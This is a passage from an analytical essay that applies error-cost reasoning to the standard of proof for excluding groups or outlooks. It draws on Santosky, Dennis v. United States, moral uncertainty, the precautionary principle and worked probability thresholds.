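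The discount for review should depend on what review achieves in practice. New York parents could ask a court to reopen a case on narrow grounds, such as fraud or new evidence, but the state's lawyer conceded that nobody had ever used this provision to overturn a finding of permanent neglect. If an excluded outlook has only an even chance of getting a review that would undo 70% of the harm, the expected reduction in harm is 35%, and the threshold is about 0.85. An appeal may deserve an even smaller discount if the judges ask only whether the evidence could support the decision.

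Wrongful admissions can also be reversible. Suppose the decider could exclude the outlook later, in time to prevent half the harm. A then falls to 0.5, and the threshold for permanent exclusion rises to about 0.95. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when only the admission can be undone.

*Santosky* also shows why accusers should not get unlimited attempts. New York tried again to end the couple's parental rights after failing in an earlier case. If each attempt against a harmless outlook has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one wrongful exclusion, so a second attempt should require new facts.

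### When a wrongful admission would be catastrophic

The same formula can justify exclusion on very weak evidence. If a wrongful exclusion does 9 units of harm and a wrongful admission does 91, the threshold for exclusion is a 9% probability that the outlook is harmful. The decider should then exclude an outlook that is 90% likely to be harmless.

Excluding a group without proof is sometimes reasonable. If a group had a 10% chance of releasing a deadly pathogen, few people would want to wait for proof before locking its laboratory. High standards of proof also harm people. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, argues for a lower standard for serial offenders, since those who are 70% or 80% likely to be guilty almost always go free now.

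But a threshold this low can also be a sign that someone has misjudged how bad each kind of error would be. Jellema considers locking up repeat violent offenders for up to two years to prevent further violence. If releasing a dangerous person is ten times worse than detaining a harmless one, the threshold is about 10%, which Jellema finds far too low. The ten-to-one ratio came from comparing three days in hospital with a killing. Adjusting the ratio for a two-year detention and a less serious crime raises the threshold to about 50%.

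This is a sensible check, but someone could keep adjusting the costs until the threshold gives the answer they want. Publishing each version of the costs, with the reason for every change, would make this easier to notice.

### The standards in use

| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable belief | The minister believes the charge and has reasonable grounds for it | British bans on the People's Mojahedin and Palestine Action |
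| Reasonable and credible basis | Credible information that supports the listing, not just suspicion | The UN Ombudsperson's reviews |
| Sufficient certainty | Confidence in a forecast, with some doubt allowed | The Cologne court's order on the AfD |
| More likely than not | A probability above 0.5 | Ordinary civil claims, and New York's rule before *Santosky* |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A firm conviction, short of the criminal standard | *Santosky*, *Cruzan*, and American deportation cases |
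| Beyond reasonable doubt | Most scholars suggest between 0.90 and 0.99 | Criminal convictions |

The order of the first three is approximate, because nobody has attached probabilities to them.

The table follows the error-cost rule only loosely. A British court must be sure of guilt before it fines someone for shoplifting, but a minister can ban an organisation on reasonable belief. A wrongful listing is no less harmful because bans and asset freezes are preventive, which is the usual defence of the lower standard. Under the error-cost rule, a better defence would be that review quickly corrects mistakes, but the People's Mojahedin waited years for its listing to be corrected.

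### Whose costs?

The rule needs values for W and A, and people who disagree about morality will disagree about these too. Jellema describes a 2011 survey on the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought that restraining someone unnecessarily was as bad as failing to restrain 141 people who needed it. The median doctor thought that failing to restrain someone who needed it was seven times as bad as restraining someone unnecessarily. The patients' ratio gives a threshold of 99.3% and the doctors' gives 12.5%.

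An outlook's followers are like the patients, and the people who fear it are like the doctors. Voting on how to weigh the harms would usually mean adopting the majority's fears.

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord offer another approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should, where possible, weight each theory's verdict by how likely they think it is to be true. Suppose a decider gives equal weight to two views. One sets W at 9 and A at 1, and the other reverses those values. W and A then both average 5, so the threshold is 0.5.

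The weakness of this method is that moral theories have no common unit. If the second view's numbers were multiplied by 100, its own threshold would still be 0.10, but the averages would become 54.5 and 450.5. The shared threshold would fall to about 0.11, almost the same as the second view's. A small sect that considered blasphemy infinitely bad could determine the shared threshold by itself.

One solution is to rescale the views so that each has the same total to distribute between W and A, which brings the threshold back to 0.5. This gives too little weight to a view that really does have more at stake. That drawback seems acceptable for exclusion, because without rescaling every party would gain by exaggerating its stakes.

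Tribe suggests a different safeguard. Officials who run no risk of being falsely convicted themselves may set the standard of proof too low, and Tribe contrasts their choice with the one people would make if they did not know their future place in society. An exclusion rule could imitate that ignorance by fixing W and A before anyone has accused a particular outlook. The protection would be only partial, because large groups would still have a fair idea of who was likely to be accused.

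### Moral doubt inside the probability

So far p has been the probability that an outlook is intolerable, which combines a prediction with a moral judgment. Suppose a decider is 95% sure that adherents would make their children fast for a week, and 60% sure that this would be bad enough to justify exclusion. Multiplying the two gives 0.57, well below 0.90.

Counting moral doubt in this way protects the respondent when the decider is humble. A zealot who is certain that the practice is intolerable reaches 0.95 on the same evidence and excludes the outlook. No witness could correct the zealot's figure, because the disagreement is about whether the practice is tolerable, not about what adherents would do.

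The people who write the rule should therefore settle the moral question first, by listing the kinds of conduct that justify exclusion. Whoever decides each case would then judge only whether the evidence proves such conduct. In *Santosky* the judges worried that New York's vague test for neglect left decisions "unusually open to the subjective values of the judge".

### A decider who exaggerates the danger

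However small p is, a large enough A will justify exclusion. If W is 9 and p is 0.01, any A above 891 is enough. An accuser who can't find more evidence can therefore strengthen the case for exclusion by describing a worse catastrophe, which raises A.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate the government's violent overthrow. The prosecution had offered no evidence of a present danger of revolution, according to vLex's encyclopedia entry on the case. In the lower court, Judge Learned Hand had asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified restricting speech, and by that test revolution was grave enough to justify the restriction even if it was improbable.

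Judge Hand did face a serious question about how long a government must wait once it has discovered a conspiracy. One answer comes from the precautionary principle. Under the version adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to exclusion, the principle would support acting before the danger is proved, since proof may come too late.

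The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions also carry risks, so a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option. Permanent exclusion, for example, may itself be a serious and irreversible harm. Schauer, in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, observes that most disputes about free speech concern whether certain words caused a certain harm. Such links are hard to prove or disprove, so precaution could justify restricting almost any radical outlook. The principle makes a better case for temporary limits while investigators gather evidence than for permanent exclusion.

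Requiring a minimum probability of harm would restrain the decider more directly. Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that the Supreme Court has done this in disputes between free speech and national security, refusing to count dangers that are too unlikely. This corrects for governments knowing more than their critics, and for judges, like everyone else, overestimating the probability of unlikely but frightening events. Germany's requirement that a party could succeed before it can be banned has a similar effect.

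For permanent exclusion, the minimum could reasonably be 0.5, however large A is said to be. That will occasionally let in an outlook that the error-cost rule would have excluded, and the result could be terrible. But temporary limits would still be available below 0.5, and the minimum would stop accusers from using a more frightening story in place of evidence.

Deciders can also set W too low. Tribe reports Kaplan's view that jurors do not usually hear about a defendant's earlier convictions because they might conclude that wrongly convicting such a person would do little harm. People who despise an outlook may feel the same about its followers. They may also hope that the charge is true, which can affect how they read the evidence and how much proof they ask for. Tribe therefore wants lawmakers, not the people who decide the case, to choose the standard. *Santosky* similarly requires the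 standard to be set in advance, so that both sides know how the risk of error is divided between them.

### Three findings instead of one

Once the rule defines intolerable conduct, an accuser should have to prove three things: that the outlook requires such conduct, that its holders would carry it out, and that nothing short of exclusion would stop them. Translators and adherents can help with the first, and records of past behaviour with the second. The third requires people who know how well inspections, policing or limits on weapons have worked elsewhere.

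Suppose the decider is 90% sure of each of the three findings. If the findings are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That is far below the 0.90 needed for permanent exclusion in the earlier example, and almost exactly at the threshold for an exclusion that review can largely undo. To reach 0.90 overall, the decider would have to be about 96.5% sure of each finding.

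The findings may not be independent. If the only doubt is about one witness whose testimony supports all three, the findings are either all true or all false, and the combined probability stays at 0.90. If no two of them could be false at once, the combined probability is 0.70. The decider can avoid assuming independence by asking how likely the second finding is if the first is true, and how likely the third is if both are.

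American criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt both for each element of a crime and for guilt as a whole, as Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) note. The standard for exclusion should likewise apply both to each finding and to the overall conclusion. If it applied only to the separate findings, a decision-maker could accept each of the three at a probability of 0.90 and exclude an outlook that had more than a one in four chance of not meeting the test for exclusion.

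A respondent could try to exploit the multiplication by dividing the charge into more findings. But narrower findings should usually be easier to establish, so each should have a higher probability. The rule should fix the list of findings in advance to prevent arguments about how to count them.

The second finding is a prediction, and some American laws apply two standards to predictions, requiring the court to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a person is "likely" to cause serious harm. According to Jellema, one scholar calculated that, for a particular risk assessment tool, a predicted risk of 65% was needed for 90% confidence that the true risk was above 50%. Combining the standards is useful when evidence is limited. But another scholar, Christopher Slobogin, calls the combination a possible "sleight of hand", because it lets a court announce near certainty about what may be an even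 chance of harm. The decider should publish both the likelihood of harm and its confidence in that figure.

### What a lesser limit does to the threshold

The third finding often matters most. Suppose an intolerable outlook would do 30 units of harm if nobody restricted it. Inspections would prevent 24 units and exclusion would prevent all 30. If the outlook is harmless, inspections would do it 1 unit of harm and exclusion would do it 9.

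| Choice | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Exclusion instead of doing nothing | 9/39, or 0.23 |
| Inspections instead of doing nothing | 1/25, or 0.04 |
| Exclusion instead of inspections | 8/14, or 0.57 |

If exclusion were the only option, the decider could exclude the outlook at a probability of 0.23. When inspections are also available, exclusion adds only 6 units of protection and an extra loss of 8, so the decider needs a probability of 0.57. An accuser who doesn't mention inspections can therefore make weak evidence look sufficient for exclusion.

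The law often allows milder measures on weaker proof. Teichman (2018) argues that legislators create offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter sentences, so that punishment roughly follows the probability that someone deserves it. Germany's exclusion of parties from public funding follows a similar pattern.

Accusers who can't prove the case for exclusion might instead ask for one small limit after another. An outlook could lose its funding, then its right to recruit, then most of its resources, without anyone having to meet the higher standard of proof for exclusion. The decider should therefore add each proposed limit to those already in force, and require that higher standard if together they would leave the outlook with little of its share.
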